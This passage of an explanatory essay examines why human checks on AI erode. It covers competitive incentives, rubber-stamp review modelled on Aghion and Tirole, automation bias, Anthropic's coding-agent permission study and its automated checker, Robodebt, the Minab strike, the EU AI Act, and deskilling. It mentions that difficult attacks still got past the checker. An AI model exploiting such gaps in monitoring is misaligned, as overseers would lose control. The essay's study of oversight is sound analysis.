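Kulveit and colleagues describe two further incentives. Employers must meet minimum wage and safety standards and make social security contributions for human workers, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. A firm may therefore find an AI cheaper than a human checker partly because of how governments tax and regulate work. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. Fewer people can then do the work, so firms have more reason to automate it, even if the original expectation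 was premature. This cycle need not continue indefinitely, because a shortage of skilled people should raise their pay and attract some back.

### Competition between states

Morgan MacInnes and co-authors argue that competition between states also forces them to adopt effective technologies. A government may dislike what a technology would do to its society, but if other countries grow stronger by using it, refusing could leave the country open to attack or coercion. Citizens can't replace a defeated state as easily as the staff of a failed firm can find other jobs.

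*Technological Change and the International System* (2021) offers some historical support. Over the 200 years it examines, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states. Governments also promoted adoption when they worried about growing international competition. But a state that adopts a technology quickly may still have a choice, and it can adopt the technology while leaving decisions about its use to humans. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

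Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that such limits will hold across the armed forces. They expect governments to rely on automated defence because a force without it would be outmatched. They argue that authority passes to AI through many small decisions that each save time or money. Their argument rests on incentives, and they cite no military that has already given up control. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a few companies and one between the US and China, and thinks that only money and physical limits constrain them.

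### Anthropic's training delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic later slowed down alone in one respect. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

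*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation for the pause. Anthropic had decided that its next models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted to make the model's behaviour match its developers' intentions more closely and to protect the model's weights better against theft. No safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

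In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research and development continued.

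Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for further capabilities research. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their similarity isn't independent confirmation.

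Amodei and Lifland may both be right about the six-week delay, since a company's position in a close race is different from the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. But if the delay set capabilities back by only a few days, Anthropic probably gave up less of its lead than six weeks would suggest. The case shows that a company can choose to slow down without an accident or a legal order forcing it to, but it is weaker evidence that a company would make a large sacrifice while its rivals carried on.

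Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much Anthropic held back. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. After Anthropic announced earlier, temporary changes of pace, Fortune (2026) quoted former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, who wanted predictable slowdowns that others could verify. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic had argued in June that a pause would hold only if the leading companies joined and could show that they had slowed down. Firms in the repeated game face the same problem, because they can't reward each other for keeping checks they can't see.

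In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but describes an opposing force. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies much more interested in the practice. If this is right, competition for staff adds to the incentive to keep checks. This is the account of a chief executive with an interest in the conclusion, however, and even Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable.

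### What favours human checks

Courts can make a firm pay for what its AI does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot misinformed a bereaved passenger about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the passenger received only about C$800, and few people would bring a case for so little. Liability influences firms more when a single error causes a large loss and the victim can trace it to the firm. It doesn't help the electrician whose agent underprices her work, because she bears the loss herself.

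Insurance can make a distant risk affect this year's budget. In the earlier example, an insurer that charged £150,000 more to cover a firm without checks would remove the £100,000 gain from dropping them. If the insurer charged every firm the same, insurance would instead encourage the firm to drop its checks, because the insurer would pay for the errors.

Professional rules can solve the two-firm problem more directly by binding both firms at once. Since January 2025, for example, California has required a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. If the state enforces the rule, an insurer that complies doesn't lose business to a Californian rival that lets software decide.

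Some firms bring people back because customers want to deal with a person. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, and its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Customers who want a person can preserve human checks in part of a market. Suppose they will pay an extra 1.5 points to the only firm that still offers one. That firm earns 2.5 with its checks and would earn only 2 without them. Its rival still prefers the 4 it earns without checks, so each firm serves a different kind of customer. This resembles the mixed outcome in Hila's model.

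Several of these forces weaken as AI improves. If dropping checks caused one extra £400,000 error a year instead of two, and customers still recovered their losses in one case in five, the expected liability would fall from £160,000 to £80,000. The firm would then gain by dropping its checks. That might be the right choice if errors were all that mattered. But its staff would also get less practice at the work, and damages paid to customers don't account for the firm's declining ability to take the work back.

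A firm can also comply with a rule cheaply by employing someone to approve whatever the AI recommends. An inspector can easily confirm that a clinician signed a refusal, but will find it much harder to check whether the clinician read the file.

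## Human review that no longer decides

A clinician may lack the time to read the files before signing the refusals that an insurer's software recommends. Or the software may have been right so often that reading the files seems pointless. If she signs without reading them, the software in effect makes the decision, though the law treats it as hers.

Organisations had this problem long before AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority from "real authority", their term for effective control over decisions. Shareholders have limited control over a company's board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose. Shareholders, boards and executives can all say no, but they seldom do if the people below them know much more and want roughly the same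 things.

### Why a better adviser gets less scrutiny

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior decides how hard to investigate a choice that a subordinate is also investigating. Applied to AI, the model can treat the superior as a human reviewer and the subordinate as an AI adviser. The reviewer finds out which option is best with probability *E*, which rises with her effort. If she doesn't find out, she accepts whatever the adviser proposes, because her own guess would probably be worse. The adviser has probability *e* of being informed and so having something to propose. *α* is the probability that its interests match hers, in which case it proposes the option she would have picked. A mismatch might just mean that the AI's maker trained it to cut costs.

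Suppose the best option is worth 1 to the reviewer and a mismatched one is worth nothing. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost of checking general, but a convenient choice is *E*²/2, which makes each further gain in certainty more expensive than the last. Her expected payoff is then:

*E* + (1 − *E*)*αe* − *E*²/2

A little more checking brings a benefit of 1 − *αe*, because it helps only when the adviser would have offered nothing or the wrong option. At the margin it costs *E*. She does best where the benefit equals the cost:

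*E* = 1 − *αe*

If *α* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.5, her best effort is 0.55. She makes 55% of the decisions herself and approves the adviser's proposal without examining it in about 23% of cases. In the rest, neither knows enough to act. If *α* and *e* both rise to 0.95, her best effort falls to about 0.10, and she approves the proposal unexamined in 86% of cases.

That is a large transfer of control, and the reviewer is right to allow it because her payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.91. If she kept checking at the old rate, her payoff would be only 0.80, because most of her checks would confirm what the adviser had already proposed.

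Suppose she believes *α* is 0.95 but it is really 0.6. She still checks at a rate of 0.10, expecting a payoff of 0.91 but getting 0.61. In principle she could discover the error, because in 100 decisions she would investigate about ten and disagree with the adviser in about four of them, when she had expected to disagree in fewer than one. But the model assumes that a check reveals the truth. If she checks by reading a well-written recommendation and finding it plausible, she may go on overestimating *α* for years.

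In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate works harder when the superior interferes less, so a superior who gives up some control gets more initiative in return. This benefit may not carry over to AI, because software doesn't become discouraged when a reviewer overrules it. A company that checks its AI less saves the reviewer's time but shouldn't expect better proposals.

### Thirty-two seconds per decision

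A reviewer also checks less when checking becomes more burdensome. If overload doubles the burden of her effort from *E*²/2 to *E*², her optimal effort in the first example falls from 0.55 to about 0.28. Aghion and Tirole note that an overloaded superior unintentionally endorses many poor projects.

Suppose three reviewers, each working six hours a day, must together approve 2,000 automated decisions daily. They have about 32 seconds per decision. If a proper check takes five minutes, they can do 216 a day, or about 11% of the total. The company would need 28 reviewers to check every decision properly.

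Three reviewers might do most good by checking the 216 riskiest decisions properly and leaving the rest unchecked, but a rule that a person must approve every decision pushes them towards spending 32 seconds on each one. People are especially likely to skip independent checks under a heavy mental load, according to a 2010 synthesis of aviation, medical and military research that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises. The evidence on time pressure alone is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task.

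### How strong automation bias is

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem the machine didn't flag. Estimates of its strength depend heavily on who takes part in the study. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the studies reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, where experts did work resembling their own. People paid by the task have little reason to study the advice, so some of the apparent trust in machines may be the result of rushing.

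Errors in AI advice can mislead experts too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the rest. The trial was small and no patient was at risk, but it suggests that general training gives little protection against such errors.

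In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. People with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An employer who picks its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers may therefore leave more mistakes uncorrected.

Some professionals resist a machine's advice for long periods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Their independence improved decisions only if they judged better than the tool. A reviewer who overrules good advice has control but uses it to do harm, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether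 they leave correct output alone.

### Explanations, warnings and delays

Having the AI explain its recommendations can make over-reliance worse. In a 2021 experiment described in the same work, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and teams did no better than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. When an AI cites a contract clause, the reviewer can look it up in seconds, but a list of five factors behind a credit score gives her more to read without a quick way to tell whether the score is right.

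Another approach makes people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people, who had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. The designs also take time, and a 30-second wait would use up nearly all of the 32 seconds the three reviewers have for each decision.

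Warnings would help most if they appeared only on the doubtful cases. A general warning that the system can make mistakes applies equally to every output, so it doesn't help the reviewer find the errors. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving users better information about the risk of failure, but acknowledge that measuring an AI's uncertainty is still a serious technical problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging an AI that was usually right, likewise concludes that giving them useful help is difficult.

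### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide unusually detailed data on human review because many of them ask permission before each action. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because 97% of the requested actions could be safe and users could be rejecting only the unsafe ones.

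Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

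Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated checker, which blocked 937 of them. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the checker had allowed. Requiring both the checker and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, so adding a person would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The company ran this study to support a product change, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. But users' settings suggest many had already stopped reviewing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had given standing permission for some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off.

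In August, Anthropic made the automated checker the default for individual and team plans. Users can still choose manual approval, and the agent asks for approval again after the checker blocks three actions in a row. On these figures, most users lose little protection, because their own approvals provided so little. But they now depend on a second system from the same company. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, the checker still missed 7% of deliberately difficult attacks after Anthropic improved it.

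By contrast, when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans come up less often than commands and concern what the programmer is trying to achieve. People evidently do refuse when the question is worth their attention, which is a reason for agents to ask fewer and larger questions.

Experienced users also supervise differently from beginners. The Decoder reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%, and interruptions had risen from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be better supervision than approving every step out of habit, but it works only while someone is watching. The longest-running sessions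 now last more than 40 minutes without a pause, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

### Robodebt

Governments can lose effective review with much simpler software. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the system could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months and correctly reported no income. Averaging assigned her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, which produced a debt she didn't owe.

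Staff used to investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by asking employers for payslips. The automated scheme sent about 20,000 notices a week. The department could keep up this pace only because it left recipients to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from years before.

From 2017, members of an independent appeals tribunal set aside some of the scheme's debts because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department didn't appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and didn't bind later cases. The tribunal could therefore set aside debts that reached it but had almost no control over the scheme.

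The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. Robodebt was therefore partly a failure to act on warnings, which more attentive frontline reviewers wouldn't have fixed.

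### Maven and the Minab strike

The American military used AI to choose targets in its 2026 war with Iran, and the role of human review in one disastrous strike is still in dispute. The Maven Smart System, built on Palantir software, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets and help staff rank them and select weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before and an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken much longer than that, since many people work in parallel and planners had listed some targets well in advance.

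On that first day, 28 February, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 deaths, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 182, according to KEYT. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the US at fault. The probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

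Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the school stood within a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a list people had compiled over decades. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two, but their information was outdated and gave them little reason to doubt it. Albergotti argues that software comparing old and new images, or even an internet search, might have prevented the strike. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also treats the strike as an institutional failure and compares it with US strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021.

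Later reports described a larger role for AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed reliance on Maven, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't determine whether the software was at fault.

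Both accounts could be partly right, because Maven could have turned an old database entry into a recommendation that a person then approved. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. If so, the military kept formal authority over the strike, but we don't know whether that person had the time or the information to refuse. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for such reviews is "exceedingly small". Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine decides.

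### What the EU requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

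The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act would not apply to Maven, because it exempts military systems. It probably wouldn't apply to a European system like Robodebt either, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only follow simple rules written entirely by people.

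The Act requires much more than a signature. But it sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could assign 2,000 decisions a day to three well-trained people who can reverse any of them. Agents make compliance even harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight assume a person judges a single output, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks.

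Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, objects to relying on such duties at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies and concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement can do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who approves its output, and blame that person when the system fails. The AI Act is less exposed to this criticism than a rule that requires only a human reviewer, because it also requires risk management, testing and adequate accuracy.

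Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that people can actually oversee it. A developer relying on permission requests would then have to defend a catch rate like the 13.6% in Anthropic's study.

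## Loss of skill and the difficulty of going back

A reviewer has to know the work to catch an AI's mistakes, and people mostly learn work by doing it. When an AI system takes over a task, people stop practising it. Reviewers may then get worse at checking, and an organisation that wants to drop the system may have nobody who can do the job without it. Some of the most direct evidence of this loss of skill comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies.

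### Doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Four Polish clinics introduced such software in late 2021 but used it only on certain dates, so their doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after.

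The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, but these are rare enough that a study of this size could easily miss a change.

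The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so the season or a change in the kind of patients could explain some of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises these objections, and its search found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming the fall on AI alone, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

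A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after giving it up. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the less experienced group's final rate was not clearly better or worse than its starting rate.

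Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. So the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software enough to lose any skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. And the results may not conflict, because the Norwegian data allow for a fall of up to 24% in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp, while the Polish data suggest a fall of between 11% and 47% in the odds of finding an adenoma.

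The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a more encouraging study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. The doctors' unaided detection didn't decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas got better. However, the team included developers of the software, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years anyway. Together, the three studies suggest that experienced doctors may do worse when a familiar tool is off, but nobody has shown that the loss lasts.

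### Short trials in arithmetic, programming and writing

Trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI give better evidence of cause, though most last less than an hour. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems with or without a chatbot that already had the answers. The AI group then lost access to the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others.

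That gap is probably exaggerated. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could meet that threshold with the chatbot's help. In the second trial, they tested everyone before introducing the chatbot, and the gap shrank to 71% for people who had used AI against 77% for those who hadn't. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%. People who had used AI also skipped more questions once they lost access to it in the first and third trials. In the second, the difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance.

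How people used the chatbot seemed to matter a lot. In the second trial, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may simply have been keener to learn. Participants were also paid the same whatever their score, and Liu and colleagues tested them immediately after removing the chatbot. A drop after 10 to 15 minutes is more likely to reflect missed practice and lower patience than forgotten arithmetic.

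In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs one of the researchers. The AI group was not clearly faster at the tasks. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

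Four participants left all the coding to the AI. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39%. Seven others asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and here too the participants chose their own approach.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

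The evidence from other tasks is weaker or more mixed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the price of AI help with logic puzzles. People's scores rose by 1.95 with no AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help, but the gap between no help and cheap help could easily be chance. In a study of writing that Shen and Tamkin cite, AI improved people's posts, emails and performance reviews, but they wrote no better afterwards on their own, which is a lack of lasting improvement rather than a loss of skill.

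AI can also help people learn. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people learned from an AI's explanations when they had to reach the decision themselves. When the AI recommended a decision, they made better decisions at the time but learned less.

### Failing to learn a skill and losing one

The Polish doctors had decades of skill to lose, while the programmers were all new to the library they were using. Writers on medical training call the doctors' problem "deskilling" and the programmers' problem "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds "mis-skilling", in which someone picks up an AI's errors.

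The same person can face more than one of these risks. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had been coding for at least seven years but were beginners with this library. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) therefore treats being a learner as a stage a person is at in a particular subject, not as a type of person. It also notes that usage data from AI products come mostly from skilled workers and don't reveal who is learning what. Controlled studies measure learning, but mostly among students and novices, and they don't follow people through years of work.

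People usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it the first time, and a doctor whose detection rate has slipped still knows what an adenoma looks like. Someone who never learned the skill has nothing to recover and may not know what good work looks like. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, pooled randomised trials and found that AI helps beginners detect adenomas. There is much less evidence on whether beginners who train with AI can later manage without it. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial showed no clear loss once the software was removed, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals might restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence.

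### Where future experts come from

A trainee also needs a job to learn in. Employers often recover the cost of training beginners by giving them routine work, such as first drafts and simple repairs, which is also the work AI can most easily take over.

A trainee might cost £25,000 a year and do routine work worth £20,000. The employer then pays a net £5,000 a year, or £20,000 over a four-year training, for the prospect of a skilled worker. If an AI system can do the same routine work for £1,000 a year, the trainee's work saves the employer only £1,000, and the net cost of training rises to £24,000 a year, or £96,000 over four years. The employer may also lose all of that money if a rival hires the trainee away at the end. Each employer would rather recruit experts whom someone else has trained, but if all employers do this, nobody trains new experts.

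When a profession stops training people, the shortage of experts appears only years later. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, of whom 40 retire each year, and 40 people start an eight-year training program every year. If employers stop taking trainees, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for eight years, because people already in training keep qualifying. By year ten it has fallen to 920, and employers begin training 40 people a year again. The first of them qualify in year 18, when only 600 experts are left. The number then stops falling but doesn't recover, since 40 people qualify and 40 retire each year. To get back to 1,000, the profession has to train more people than it used to, with fewer experts to teach them.

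Employers could soften this by raising pay, persuading people to retire later or using AI to shorten the training. If AI can do the experts' work too, employers may not need 1,000 experts. But that makes any fallback harder to keep, because the people who could work without the system are retiring. Total white-collar employment doesn't show how far this has gone, since an employer can keep its headcount steady and still stop hiring beginners.

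### A model of adoption and return

Individual losses of skill could make a whole population slow to stop using AI. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models people who do the same task either alone or with AI. Someone who works alone earns *s*, their skill on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who uses AI earns *b*, whatever their skill.

Skill grows towards 1 while a person works alone and decays towards 0 while they rely on AI. In the main example, a complete beginner who works alone for *t* units of time reaches a skill of 1 − e^(−0.2*t*), and an expert who relies on AI for the same time falls to e^(−0.2*t*). After five units, the beginner has reached 63% of full skill and the expert has dropped to 37%.

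About once per unit of time, each person looks at someone else chosen at random. If the two work differently, the first person copies the second with this probability:

0.5 + 0.4 × (the other person's earnings − one's own)

An AI user who earns 0.6 and meets an expert who earns 1 therefore has a 0.66 probability of giving up AI. But people copy what others do without working out what they would earn by doing the same. An AI user who gives up AI then earns what their own eroded skill can bring in, which may be close to zero.

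Under these rules, AI use spreads whenever *b* exceeds the average skill of the people working without AI. In a population of experts that average is 1, so AI use spreads only if *b* is above 1. The rate of skill loss doesn't affect this threshold, because the experts haven't lost any skill yet.

Once everybody uses AI, the only people working without it are those who have just given it up. They start with no skill and at first earn almost nothing. Each time they reconsider, they meet an AI user and may go back to using AI. The population returns to independent work only if each person who gives up AI persuades, on average, more than one other person to give it up before going back. Lambiotte shows that this happens when their skill, averaged over the time they work without AI, is higher than *b*.

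A simplified calculation gives a rough value for that average. If people copied each other half the time regardless of earnings, those who gave up AI would go back at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, while relearning at a rate of 0.2. Their average skill would be:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29

In the full model, the least skilled people go back soonest, so those who hold out are slightly more skilled, and the threshold is 0.32. A dependent population leaves AI only once it is less than a third as valuable as expert work.

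When *b* is between 0.32 and 1, the outcome depends on the population's history. If *b* is 0.6, for example, a population of experts earns 1 each and does not adopt AI, while a population that already depends on AI earns 0.6 each and keeps using it, even though everyone in it would be better off if they all retrained. Without skill erosion, both thresholds would be 1 and history would not matter.

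### Why relearning matters more than forgetting

Faster relearning makes return easier. If people regain skill twice as fast, at a rate of 0.4, the threshold of return rises from 0.32 to 0.49, because those who give up AI regain more skill before they are tempted to use it again. Faster forgetting doesn't change this threshold, because people in a fully dependent population have no skill left when they give up AI, however quickly they lost it.

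How fast skill erodes matters earlier, before a population has settled into using AI or working alone. With *b* at 0.6 and skills that have had time to adjust, there is a tipping point in the share of people using AI. Above it everyone ends up using AI, and below it everyone returns to working alone. The tipping point is 59% in Lambiotte's main example, 48% if skill erodes twice as fast, and 71% if it erodes half as fast.

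The outcome also depends on who has the skill, even when adoption and average skill start out the same. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 700 use AI and 600 are experts, with *b* still at 0.6. If all 300 non-users and 300 of the users are experts, the model predicts that the population will return to working alone. If only 120 of the non-users and 480 of the users are experts, it predicts that everyone will end up using AI.

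Near the boundary between these outcomes, an expert who works without AI has about as much influence on which one occurs as 2.9 experts who use it. The non-user's earnings reflect their skill, so other people see it and copy them. An AI user earns *b* whatever their skill, so their skill has no influence until they stop using AI, and by then they will have lost some of it. The ratio rises to about five if skill erodes twice as fast.

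An organisation could therefore overestimate its ability to work without AI if it only counts its qualified staff. If two hospitals employ the same number of good diagnosticians, the one where some of them regularly work without AI is better placed to go back than the one where they all use it.

### When a temporary advantage becomes permanent

A population can come to depend on AI even if its reason for adopting it was temporary. To study temporary advantages, Lambiotte adds random experimentation: 2% of the time, people choose a way of working without regard to earnings. Without this, a population of experts would have no AI users to copy. Experimentation also keeps a few people working each way, which makes it easier for the population to adopt AI and to leave it. The threshold above which the population adopts AI falls from 1 to about 0.82, and the threshold below which it leaves AI rises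 from 0.32 to about 0.48.

The simulation starts with *b* at 0.6 and few people using AI. Then *b* jumps to 1.2, as it might if a supplier cut its price, and later falls back to 0.6. For each length of time that *b* stays at 1.2, the simulation runs 20 times with 10,000 people. When *b* stays there for 15 units of time, none of the populations remains dependent on AI. At 16 units 30% of them do, and from 17 units on they all do.

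The switch is abrupt because AI use and skill erosion reinforce each other. During the boost, AI use first has to spread from a small minority, and then the new users' skills have to fade. If *b* drops back early, people who return to working alone still have enough skill to earn more than 0.6, and others copy them. If *b* drops back slightly later, they earn less than the AI users around them and soon start using AI again. This lasting dependence is another case of hysteresis.

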